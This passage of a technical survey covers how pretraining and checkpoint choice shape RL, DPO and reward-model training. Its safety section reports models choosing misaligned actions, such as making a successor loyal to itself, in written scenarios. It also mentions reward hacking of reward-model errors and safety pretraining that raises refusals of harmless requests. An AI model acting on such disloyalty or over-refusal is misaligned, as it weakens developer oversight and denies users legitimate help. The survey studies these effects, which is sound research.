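Gemma's jump from zero to 47.6% looks like an exception. Qu checked the training prompts and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, though it had solved none of the 150 test problems. Those few successes were apparently enough for training to work. Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 4.6% success rate would do so about 5% of the time.

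The dispute matters less for choosing a checkpoint than it might seem, because both sides expect a run to stall if the starting model never succeeds and only fully correct answers earn a reward. They disagree about what happens on problems near the limit of what the model can solve. Remedies there include partial credit, easier prompts, and outside help, such as guidance from a teacher model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies these problems, adds teacher guidance on them, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256.

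### What carries over to preference rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. A reward model instead gives graded scores, and two different answers almost never get the same score. Groups of answers with no training signal are therefore rare, and a policy can improve in small steps, as one did with partial credit on the competition problem.

A graded score does not help a checkpoint that refuses a legitimate question every time, because the reward model can only rank refusals against each other. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, the differences in their scores are mostly the reward model's errors, but training will still update the model on them.

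Best-of-N sampling can test for both problems before training. The developer samples, say, 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and scores them with the reward model intended for training. A second reward model, trained on different preference pairs, then scores the answers the first model picked from groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64. If the second model's scores rise with group size, the checkpoint already produces better answers and the first model can identify them. If only the first model's scores rise, the selection is exploiting that model's errors, and reinforcement learning would probably do the same. The two models may share some errors, such as a bias toward long answers, so people should also compare a sample of the picks.

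Ranking checkpoints by the best of several sampled answers can reverse their ranking by average reward. Suppose checkpoint A's answers have an average reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and checkpoint B's have an average of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers has an average reward of about 1.5 for A and 2.1 for B.

The KL penalty limits how much of this advantage training can use. Picking the best of N answers moves a model away from its starting point by a divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. For a given β, the sampled rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ also give an estimate of the highest value that the training objective can reach on a prompt:

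$$\beta \log \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{r_i/\beta} \Big)$$

This estimate is β times the logarithm of $Z(x)$ from the exact solution, with an average over samples replacing the sum over all answers. At β = 1, A and B score almost the same, at 1.05 and 1.02. At β = 0.5, B scores 1.34 and A scores 1.09. A developer who plans to use a large β to keep the policy close to its starting point therefore has less reason to prefer B, the more varied model. When β is small, a few very high scores dominate the estimate, so it needs many samples and a reward model that is reliable at high scores.

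Best-of-N is a less direct test for DPO, which learns from stored pairs, and the preferred answers in the data matter more. A developer can compute the log-probability of each preferred answer under each candidate checkpoint and run Chen and colleagues' tournament on the results. This would at least reveal a checkpoint that assigns many of those answers a much lower probability than the other candidates do. Nobody seems to have checked how well this test predicts the result of a DPO run.

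### A test protocol

1. Draw a few hundred prompts from the training set and a similar number from a held-out set. Qu's Gemma result shows why the held-out prompts are not enough.
2. Sample at least 64 answers per prompt from each checkpoint, and 128 or more if the budget allows. Use the checkpoint's own chat template, and the same sampling settings and length limit as in the planned training.
3. If an automatic check exists, record the success rate for every prompt. Work out pass@1, pass@64 and the share of prompts that would give a mixed group at the planned group size. Read some of the rare correct answers to see whether they are guesses.
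4. Drop a checkpoint if hardly any training prompts give mixed groups, or repair it first. If it can do the separate steps, add SFT examples of whole solutions. If almost every answer is already correct, look for harder prompts.
5. Rank the remaining checkpoints by pass@64. When several of them come from one SFT run and score about the same, choose an earlier one whose held-out loss has not started to climb. Treat unusually low entropy as a reason for caution, without a fixed cutoff.
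6. For a learned reward, replace steps 3 to 5 with best-of-N under a second reward model. For DPO, compare the log-probabilities of the preferred answers.
7. Give the best two or three a short training run to catch a collapse. Aphale and Liu suggest stopping if entropy has more than halved between steps 10 and 150. A fast start is not a reason to pick a winner, because Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.
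8. Keep the results for each prompt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends listing the problems that the starting model could solve and the trained model no longer can, and nobody can make that list afterwards without a record of the start.

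## How pretraining shapes what later training can do

Two base models of the same size can respond very differently to identical training. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the same group-relative reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, using math problems and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Qwen's scores rose on both easy and hard tests, and its correct answers gradually grew longer. Llama's answers ran to the limit, typically opening with a final answer in a box and then repeating themselves. Its scores hardly improved, and they fell on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

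The training was the same, so the difference must come from the models, most likely from their pretraining data. Neither company has published that data. Researchers have therefore changed the data a model has been trained on to see whether it then responds differently, or pretrained small models on data they chose themselves.

### Habits already present in the base model

The same two models differed in a similar way on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained both models on the game with PPO. The models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

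The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. The Qwen base model showed all four more often than either Llama-3.2-3B or Llama 3.1 70B, which has over 20 times as many weights. Despite similar starting scores, Qwen had better coverage because it already wrote some answers of the kind that training could reward.

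To test whether the habits caused the gap, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama some extra training before the reinforcement learning:

| Extra training for Llama | Countdown result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions with empty or placeholder reasoning | 30–35% |
| Solutions that show the habits | Similar to Qwen |
| Wrong solutions that show the habits | Similar to Qwen |
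| 8.3 million tokens of math text rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen |
| 8.3 million tokens of math text with few of them | Limited improvement |

The wrong solutions worked as well as the correct ones, so Llama can't have improved just by learning right answers. The placeholder runs rule out length as the explanation. But Countdown rewards trial and error more than most tasks do. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, so reinforcement learning on another task might strengthen different habits. The study does not cover preference rewards.

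### One format from the mixture

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models, so they knew exactly what data each was trained on. To general math text and code they added three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM's solutions are short programs, OpenMathInstruct1's use a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2's are in ordinary language. They then ran PPO on GSM8K questions, rewarding only correct answers. Before the end of the first epoch, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost everything in TinyGSM's format, and its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time.

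Models did not always settle on the format they used most at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet it switched to TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model began with similar shares but settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, the less accurate of the two, and overall accuracy fell. A model with a billion weights settled on ordinary language, its rarest format at the start, even though TinyGSM's format had been more accurate.

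One format probably takes over because of the training process. The policy learns from its own answers, so a format that gets ahead makes up more of the next batch and gets further ahead. The exact solution to the training objective does not imply a takeover. With a right-or-wrong reward and a very small β, it gives each format a final share proportional to its starting share times its success rate. Two formats with starting shares of 62% and 28% and success rates of 20% and 50% would end up at about 47% and 53%.

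A larger KL penalty slows this down. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the 150-million-parameter model kept some of its ordinary-language answers. Pass@1 was about the same, and pass@64 held steady instead of declining. A developer who wants varied answers could therefore try a larger β before looking for another checkpoint.

The pretraining mixture also affected how much reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone improved performance on harder problems. One-billion-parameter models pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, starting from around 34%. Models pretrained without it gained four or five points, starting from below 9%. OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems modelled on that competition set, so the first group had already trained on similar problems.

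### Mid-training as a repair

To supply what Llama seemed to lack, Wang and colleagues continued its pretraining on different datasets, using 20 billion tokens per run, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each resulting model. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of high-quality math pages, clearly improved the later training. FineMath-4plus, another math collection, helped only marginally, and the model still repeated itself.

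Using long worked solutions for a tenth of the mixture led to larger gains but also to sudden collapses during reinforcement learning. A more detailed prompt and a length limit raised in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens kept training stable for 400 steps.

For the full recipe, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from refined math pages. They then made three branches, each with another 20 billion tokens that included worked problems. These are the scores before any reinforcement learning:

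| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of four math tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| Branch with long solutions | 56.1 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| Branch with short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |
| Branch with both | 64.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, the branch with long solutions had the lowest average of the three. Afterward, it matched Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two finished slightly behind. In an earlier run, checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens had similar scores, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after reinforcement learning.

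Part of the improvement comes from training on problems like those in the tests, since some of the worked problems come from datasets derived from GSM8K and MATH. Stronger reasoning models generated many of the long solutions. The experiment shows that such data can make Llama respond to later training on mathematics, but it doesn't show what data Alibaba used to train Qwen.

### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

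A model may need surprisingly little pretraining before reinforcement learning starts to work. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints throughout. From each checkpoint they ran reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, using problems modelled on GSM8K.

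After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The results between 4 and 10 billion tokens are somewhat optimistic because they leave out runs that failed to improve, which happened with some random seeds. The SFT runs used only one solution per problem. With all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32.

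Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on competition problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to pretraining. A larger model, with 4 billion weights, scored higher than the original both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger. If a model learns a task slowly, switching to a checkpoint of the same size pretrained on more relevant data may therefore help more than switching to a larger one.

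SFT lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning barely changed them. Direct reinforcement learning also raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning after SFT slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening happens because SFT comes first. The question remains open, however, because they tested only up to 32 attempts, and Yue and colleagues found that some starting models overtook their trained versions only with more attempts than that.

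### Longer pretraining and forgetting

More pretraining normally makes a better base model, but it can make a worse starting point for SFT. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an older relative of Olmo 3. The base model kept improving up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After SFT on assistant conversations, however, that checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on a set of science questions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for every checkpoint, so a badly chosen learning rate does not explain the drop.

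"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes this difficulty to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. In models with 15 to 90 million weights, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights hurt performance more the longer pretraining had lasted. At some point, this damage grows faster than the base model improves.

OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. That is between the two, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it is past the turning point.

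Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, suggest that how pretraining ends matters more than how long it lasts. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which improves the base model's scores. In SmolLM3 3B, whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining, forgetting after SFT and sensitivity to noise both rose sharply when the pretraining rate began to fall. This evidence is correlational, and the falling rate is probably not the whole cause, because Springer's small models all finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained for longer were more fragile.

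Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea directly by pretraining models with and without the final decay. The table compares the version without decay with the best version that had it:

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |
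| 8 billion weights | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |

A difference of about one point is too small to decide between model families. But if a developer has published a checkpoint from before the learning rate decay, it is worth trying for a project that begins with SFT.

None of these three studies tested preference training. A short DPO run probably carries less risk, since Wang, Yang and colleagues found that DPO changed a model's internal structure much less than SFT did. For SFT, Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that still gives good results on the task. In four models with about a billion weights each, lower rates preserved more general ability even when the models fitted the SFT data equally well.

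### Safety signals in pretraining

Pretraining also influences how a model behaves as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself.

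The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with filtered text, 51% with stories of bad behaviour and 9% with stories of good behaviour. Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same SFT and DPO, with about 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with stories of good behaviour.

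This comparison is a little unfair to preference training because the safety examples in the SFT and DPO data mostly concerned misuse by users, while the synthetic documents dealt with the same kinds of situation as the test. The documents also helped on questions from other sources, lowering the rate before SFT from 40% to 6%. But a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task.

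After SFT and DPO, the model pretrained on text about bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Adding the good examples only in mid-training, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this on an existing base model.

To reduce harmful answers from a model with 1.7 billion weights, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered web text, rewrote harmful pages to explain the dangers, added example refusals and put a marker in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the marker likely. Together these measures cut the share of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused more harmless requests. Teaching the marker only during fine-tuning was less durable, because later training on harmless data undid its effect.

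Preferences can also enter pretraining directly. In a 2023 experiment cited by Maini and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues pretrained models with around 100 million weights on text labelled with preference scores. These models were less toxic than fine-tuned ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting short reflections on safety every few hundred tokens, on the grounds that a model can learn harmful behaviour by combining harmless texts.

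According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), recent studies find that safety learned in pretraining survives later fine-tuning much better than safety added only afterwards. This durability is useful when the developer wants the trait, but a base model may also have an unwanted tendency to refuse that preference training removes only slowly.

### Judging a family with undisclosed data

Zhao and colleagues argue that undisclosed pretraining data lead to false conclusions about what fine-tuning does. The problem is especially serious for reinforcement learning on small base models, where most published successes involve Qwen, as Wang and colleagues point out. Before using such a method on Llama or Gemma, a developer should check whether it has been tested on a model family other than Qwen.

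Samples from the base model on prompts from the planned task can show much of what matters for training, including which formats the model uses, how often each one succeeds, and whether it answers before reasoning, as Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues used a small, inexpensive language model to count habits such as checking and backtracking. A habit that occurs in 1% of the model's answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 independent samples. If the most accurate format is rare, a little SFT on it is safer than relying on reinforcement learning to select it.

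Anyone with the weights can also estimate how fragile a model is by adding random noise to them and measuring how much its predictions change, as Rofin and colleagues did. This works for comparing checkpoints of a single model, but different architectures may respond differently to the same noise. To compare model families, a developer can fine-tune each candidate briefly at two or three learning rates and measure how much its scores on general tests drop.

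If a checkpoint lacks a useful habit, training it on a small set of examples that show the habit is the option that takes the least compute. Mid-training takes much more. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor hours to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. At the same rate, the OctoThinker recipe would take roughly 3,500 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model, before any reinforcement learning.

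Tests like these can't show where a trait came from, and they can miss one that appears only in situations nobody thought to test. A team that has to explain why its model behaves as it does is better off with a family such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

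## Choosing the model that the reward model is built on

A reward model is built on a pretrained language model, so in RLHF a model family's tendencies can reach the finished policy through both the reference model and the reward model. A developer who plans to use PPO or best-of-N sampling has to choose a starting checkpoint for the reward model as well as for the policy.

### From language model to reward model

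After its last layer, a language model has a vector of numbers for every token, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. The scoring layer that takes the output layer's place in a reward model uses only the vector at the end of the answer, $h(x, y)$:

$$r(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y)$$

Only the 4,096 weights in $w$ are new. The rest of the network, which produces $h$, starts as a copy of the source model, typically the SFT checkpoint, according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). Training on preference pairs then adjusts both parts.

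The preference pairs record only which answers people preferred on the prompts in the dataset. The reward model's scores for other answers depend on how its network represents them. If the source model represents an answer much like those that annotators preferred, the reward model will tend to score that answer well even though nobody has judged it.

The starting model's skills also carry over to the reward model. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models and tested them mainly on picking the one good answer out of four, where guessing would score 25%. The table shows the best result for each source. Tulu 3 is the Allen Institute's own fine-tuned version of the Llama 3.1 base model.

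| Source of the reward model | Average | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The chat models were better starting points for reward models than the base models. In mathematics, the reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct even beat one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 69.9.

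### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for inherited values in ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 family and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. An earlier study had scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

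To test this more widely, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated, instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary covers agency, which means pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which means forming relationships ("friends", "love").

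When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so Llama-based models do not simply give agency words high scores whatever the question.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the family averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation. The families overlap a good deal: with normal distributions, a random draw from the higher family would score higher than one from the lower family about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, but the gap was smaller, at 3.7 to 2.3.

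Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction on both sets of questions, so they may reflect how the models score those words in general.

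### Back to the pretrained weights

Size could have confounded this comparison, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that two of the source models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists as answers. Gemma and Llama differed in the same way as the reward models, both in their chat versions and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

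They also treated the difference between two models as a reward. Since the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the reference's probabilities by a function of the reward, any model can count as another model fine-tuned on some implicit reward, which is proportional to the difference in their log-probabilities. In practice, tokens that neither model would ever write dominate this difference. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

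$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

If one model gives a token a probability of 2% and the other gives it 40%, the log ratio is 3.0 and the weighted score is 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in 100,000 has a larger log ratio, 9.2, but a weighted score of only about 0.00005.

By this measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from Gemma 2 2B on the original question. "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Choosing a larger model from the same family is therefore unlikely to remove the difference.

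### How much preference data can change

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On Skywork, a public set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and fell for "decision".

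To see whether more data would close the gap, they trained reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The number of pairs mattered more than their source. About 100,000 pairs were enough to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma. On Skywork, Qwen's gap with the others did not narrow and may have widened.

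Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers used a different training method, which keeps the original output layer and penalises changes that would damage the model's ability to write text. That penalty may also preserve the original model's leanings, so the pair doesn't show that the differences would persist after 630,000 preferences under ordinary training.

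Christian's own runs used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and so may also have helped the source's leanings persist. Training all the weights might or might not remove more of them.

These experiments have other limits. Nearly all the answers were single words, although the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of a few tokens. Christian and colleagues tracked only agency and communion during the training runs, in models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. All the runs started from chat models, so earlier post-training may have contributed to the results alongside pretraining. They also did not train a policy using any of these reward models.

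Other traits depend more on how developers train the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reward models favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it, using only questions that each model otherwise got right. With the same training recipe, the rate was 24% for a reward model built on Qwen3 8B and 31% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B. A second reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B with a different recipe had a rate of 58%, so the recipe made far more difference than the model family. A reward model built on the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B had a rate of 43%, worse than the 24% for Qwen3 8B.

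### Reward models from another lineage

A high score on a reward model benchmark does not guarantee a good result in training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 different reward models, starting each run from the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and it scores 60.3 after DPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
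| From Tulu 3, with training prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From Tulu 3, with other training prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From Tulu 3, deliberately poor | 3 | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the top row, the benchmark score hardly affected how much the policy improved once a reward model was reasonably good.

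Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained base, so pretraining cannot explain the drop. "Lineage" here means the training after pretraining, and this result is separate from what Christian and colleagues found. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share Tulu's tokenizer, so they did not test whether a reward model from another family, such as Gemma or Qwen, would do even worse.

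The drop appears only when the policy trains on the reward model's scores, so poor judgement of the policy's early answers doesn't explain it either. When the same reward models picked the best of 16 answers from the Tulu SFT checkpoint, the three built on Llama Instruct did better than all the others. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results.

One possible cause is that a reward model can rank answers correctly while giving them nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of scores over a policy's own answers the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a score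 of 1 and every other answer 0. The variance is 0.16 for a policy that writes the excellent answer 20% of the time, but 0.001 for one that writes it 0.1% of the time, which makes the minimum training time more than five times as long.

In their experiments with a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, a perfectly accurate reward model with a low variance taught the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. They also trained reward models on different preference pairs:

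| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |

A benchmark made of other models' answers would rank the reward model in the bottom row higher, even though it is worse for training this policy. But high variance alone doesn't make a reward model the best choice. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, one had the highest variance every time but was too inaccurate to produce the largest improvement in real quality. The best reward model differed from policy to policy.

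The scale of the scores could also explain the gap. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 and found the same gap at 0.0325. But if the Llama-based reward models produce more widely spread scores, the policy would need a larger β to stay equally close to the reference. So the experiment shows that mismatched lineages can do badly, but it doesn't show why.

A reward model that shares a lineage with the policy may favor the policy's answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own source model slightly higher than other reward models do. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations, around 0.1 on average, between rewards and how closely an answer resembles a particular model's style. They warn that such a preference could inflate a policy's reward without improving quality. The gains in the PPO experiment appeared on separate tests, so inflated rewards can't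 explain them.

### Two routes into the policy

In the exact solution, the odds between two answers are the reference's odds multiplied by a factor from the reward. Suppose the reference makes an answer that stresses independence three times as likely as one that stresses family, and the reward model scores the independence answer 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, the reward contributes a factor of 7.4, and the odds become 22 to 1. If the reward model instead scores the family answer 0.2 higher, that answer becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.5, the reward's factor is only 1.5. A larger β therefore preserves more of the reference's leanings and reduces the reward model's influence.

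In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values during preference training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one pass of SFT and then DPO or PPO, on either of two preference datasets. At intervals, the models chose what a person would say about, for instance, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. The researchers used a statistical model of polite speech to estimate from these choices how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two.

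The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback pushed both models towards being informative, and HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, pushed them towards being kind. But the models did not converge, as Qwen kept a higher weight on being informative and Llama kept a higher weight on appearances.

This difference came through the starting policy and its reference model. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3, and the DPO runs used none. One measure was the balance between informing and pleasing that a speaker wants to project. PPO brought all the policies to a similar value on it, while their values still differed after DPO. The shared reward model may explain this, but the evidence covers only two model families and multiple-choice questions about one kind of social situation.

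Fine-tuning can change the leanings a model gets from pretraining. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tracked their stances on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. SFT changed the stances quickly, and how they changed depended on the data. On immigration, training Llama 3B on real chat conversations raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while training it on a synthetic instruction set raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

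Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then did much less. SimPO still raised support for climate action by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the changes minimal. The main reason for the smaller effect seems to be that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ in style. With synthetic pairs that took opposite sides, DPO raised Llama 3B's support for immigration by 53 points when the labels agreed with the model's earlier leaning, but moved the model only partway toward the preferred stance when they opposed that leaning. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, although a smaller β allowed more change.

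A policy can also learn a weaker version of its reward model's bias. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes planting a preference in a reward model's training data. The reward model then favoured a marked kind of answer by about 0.5 points, but after reinforcement learning the policy showed only 17% to 23% of that bias. The share would depend on β and the length of training, but the policy need not learn the full strength of a reward model's bias towards agency.

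### Choosing a source and checking it

For PPO and similar methods, the safest base for the reward model is the policy's own SFT checkpoint or a later one from the same line, and the training pairs should cover the prompts planned for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of downloading its weights. A team that only wants to pick the best of several answers can use the top-ranked model directly, whatever model it was built on. The same choice arises for a cost model, which scores harm and is usually built the same way.

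A shared lineage also means the reference model and reward model probably have similar value biases. Building the reward model from another family might offset some of that bias, but it risks the performance loss that Malik and colleagues saw. If a particular value matters to the product, changing the data is a more direct remedy. Bhatia's results suggest adding SFT examples that express the desired stance, and preference pairs that differ in that stance but match in length and style.

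Before training the policy, a developer can sample answers from it and have people compare some of them. The reward model's rankings should match those comparisons, and its scores should clearly separate the answers after rescaling to a common range. Comparing two or three candidate reward models on the same answers is more informative than looking at either agreement or score separation for one model alone.

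Christian's word test adds little compute, since scoring 263 words on 54 prompts takes about 14,000 evaluations, far fewer than a training run. Because single words are very different from real answers, the developer should also write pairs of full answers to the product's own prompts, equally good but different in the value at issue. A consistent gap between their scores shows that the reward model leans toward one side. To test for agreement with users, the developer can add a wrong suggestion to a question and check whether the reward model then scores a different answer highest.

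Some faults can be repaired without retraining. Fein and colleagues found the direction in $h$ that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it before computing the score. This reduced biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. The method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because removing it also made the reward models less likely to favour correct suggestions. Leanings such as Llama's towards agency may be just as hard to remove, so it is better to check for them before choosing the source.

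## Adding safety constraints to preference training

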